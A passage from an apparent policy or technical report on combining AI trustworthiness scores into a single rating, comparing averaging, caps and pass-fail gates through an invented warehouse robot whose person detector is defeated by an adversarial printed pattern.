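| Mean, capped at 30 if robustness is below 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Pass-fail, with at least 60 required for each | Fail | Pass |

System A ranks higher on the ordinary mean because its high scores elsewhere make up for its poor robustness. If the scores are weighted, it stays ahead as long as robustness has less than about 29% of the weight.

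Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, found the same dependence in published results for language models. Among eight models, GPT-4 ranked first when robustness had most of the weight, but Llama-2 ranked first when the weights were equal. Steinle proposes drawing many random sets of weights around the user's priorities and choosing the model that wins most often. This shows the role of preferences but does not protect against a single severe failure. For example, if every combination of weights is equally likely, system A beats system B in about 63% of draws.

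The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary mean, and a zero makes the total zero. But high scores still partly offset a low one, and a reader who sees a score of 62 would not expect the system to fail most attacks.

Taking the lowest score as the overall score fits NIST's remark that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it ignores all the other scores. A system with 25 for everything would rank above system A, although it is far worse in three respects and barely better in the fourth. This method also assumes that a 20 for transparency is as bad as a 20 for robustness, which few scoring schemes can justify. NIST adds that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting.

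A cap keeps the average but limits it when a critical score is too low. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses one for software agents. Its total is a weighted sum of ten scores, and security has a weight of only 8%, so without the cap a system could fail badly on security and still get a high total. If security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower, the total cannot exceed 30. The drawback is that a tiny change at the threshold can change the total greatly. If system A's robustness rose from 29.9 to 30, its total would jump from 30 to 75, although no test could reliably detect so small an improvement.

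A pass-fail gate also has a threshold, but it does not turn a narrow pass into a high score. Awadid and Robert describe how to set the threshold for robustness. The requirement is the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour at a given perturbation strength, and the tester compares the model's results with and without that perturbation. If the model narrowly fails, the tester can weaken the perturbation until the model passes, to find the strength it can withstand. The original result must still count as a failure, because the required strength should be based on the hazard and not on the model's performance.

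None of these rules accounts for how certain the scores are. A robustness score of 80 from 20 trials deserves less confidence than the same score from 2,000. Nag and colleagues give each score a separate confidence value and keep those values out of the total. Confidence is also hard to combine across sources. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence in an assurance case without checking whether the sources depend on each other. A simulation study and a proof, for example, could both be wrong if they rely on the same faulty description of the camera.

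*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that the weights and the method of combination depend on the context and the designer, so assessors should declare and justify them in a standard format, whichever rule they use. Anyone who disagreed with the weights for system A could then recalculate the result.

### One record, from test to level

In this invented example, a delivery robot works in a warehouse that admits visitors, and it must stop at least half a metre from any person. The developer allows it to fail in at most 5% of approaches to someone wearing a printed pattern, and the whole 95% confidence interval must be below that limit. In March, the developer's engineers test the robot on a moving mannequin. In September, an outside team with full knowledge of the software repeats the test.

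| Entry | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Camera, detector version 4, tracker and brakes; network attacks excluded | Same |
| Attacker's goal and means | Hide a person with a printed pattern up to 30 by 42 cm | Same |
| Attacker's knowledge | None of the robot's software | Detector, tracker and braking rules |
| Attacks and effort | Four patterns designed on public detectors; two weeks | One adaptive pattern designed for the whole approach; four weeks |
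| Worst result | 2 failures in 200 approaches (1%) | 31 failures in 50 approaches (62%) |
| 95% confidence interval | Up to 3.6% | 48% to 74% |
| Requirement | Met | Not met |
| What would void the record | A new detector, camera or braking rule; a new site; any pattern of this size that works | A new detector, camera or braking rule |

The new pattern voided the March record in September, even though that record concerned an attacker who knew nothing about the software. Anyone who obtains a copy of the pattern can print it without knowing how the detector works, so it falls within the March threat model.

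The effect on the robot's level depends on the scheme. The documented tests in March fit level 2 on Sandia's ladder. The September tests come closer to level 3 because the team searched systematically for the worst pattern, used measurements to guide the search and put numerical bounds on the result. Under a literal reading of the ladder, the robot could move up a level because of the test it failed. Darling and colleagues ask for clear numerical thresholds between levels, and requiring a minimum result at each level would prevent this.

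Suppose the operator had justified T3 on the T0–T5 scale for deliveries among visitors. The safety evidence no longer supports that claim, so the level has to fall. T1 remains possible if the operator restricts the robot to a narrow, predefined route, supervises it continuously and has independent limits on its speed and force. Without those limits, the robot drops to T0. The operator could also try to keep T3 for a smaller area that only uniformed staff may enter, provided somebody enforces the rule.

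An average would change much less. Suppose the robustness score is 100 minus the upper end of the confidence interval, and the other scores are 95, 90 and 85 as before. The minimum falls from 85 to 26, but the mean falls only from about 92 to 74, so the robot would still pass at a threshold of 70 despite entering the mannequin's safety zone in most of the September approaches.

The developer may then retrain the detector or add a separate sensor that stops the robot. Either change calls for a new record. An added sensor belongs inside the system boundary, and the next team should try to fool it and the camera together.

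### Gaming and the cost of robustness

A developer who tests harder usually gets a worse score. In the example, the robot was equally vulnerable in March and September, and only the testing effort had changed. A scheme that rewards a high robustness score without considering that effort therefore encourages developers to stop looking for weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues note that trying to break one's own defence is also difficult and slow, which leads to less rigorous tests.

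Assessors can reduce this incentive by comparing scores only between tests of equal effort and by having an outside team choose the attacks. They should ask the developer to report every attack it tried, because otherwise it can leave out the one that worked. The test should also include attacks that the developer did not use in training.

Developers can also game the formula itself. They can raise a mean by improving the documentation, which lifts the transparency score, without fixing a robustness failure. In a score like the one for humanoids, listing several weak defences can score as well as building a strong one. Darling and colleagues ask how to design criteria that lead to real improvement rather than "checkbox compliance", but don't claim to have an answer.

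A robustness target can also make a system worse in ordinary use. Suppose detector X is right 99% of the time without an attack and 20% of the time with one, while detector Y manages 93% and 70%. Averaging the two figures gives Y a score of 81.5 and X a score of 59.5, but that average matches overall accuracy only if half of all encounters involve an attack. Y makes fewer errors overall only if attacks occur in more than about 11% of encounters, which is implausible on a public road. Y could still be the better choice if errors under attack cause much more harm than other errors.

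Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against adversarial robustness instead of scoring each alone. One model is clearly better than another only if it gains on one measure without losing on the other. Neither detector in the example is clearly better, so somebody has to choose between them. Darling and colleagues propose multi-objective optimisation to make such trade-offs explicit. This method can rule out options that are worse in every respect, but as NIST points out, choosing among the rest depends on the values at stake.

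### Whether to give a single number

Several of these sources give reasons not to publish an overall score. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that the qualities it studies cannot substitute for one another, so a good average may make a system seem trustworthy even when some users have no reason to rely on it. This applies at least as well to robots, because a clear explanation of how a detector works does not help a pedestrian whom the detector misses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also advises against merging proofs, statistics, test results and operating records into one score, because each is valid under different conditions.

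One practical reason to combine scores into a single number is that, as Nag and colleagues point out, comparing ten separate scores across many systems is difficult. Steinle tested the alternative of discarding only those models that another model matches or beats on every characteristic, but this never removed more than half of the candidates. Buyers with a long list will therefore weigh the scores somehow, and if the assessor publishes no rule for doing so, they will use private rules that nobody can check.

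Whether a total score is useful depends on the decision. A total with published weights can help a buyer rank acceptable robots. An authority deciding whether a robot may operate near people needs to know whether it meets each safety requirement, not how it ranks, because a high transparency score does not show whether the robot will stop in time.

Assessors can serve both by applying the gates first and calculating a total only for systems that pass. With a minimum of 60 for each characteristic, system A would fail on robustness and receive no total, and its published profile would show why. System B would pass, and assessors would publish its total of 70 with its four separate scores and the threat model used for the robustness score.
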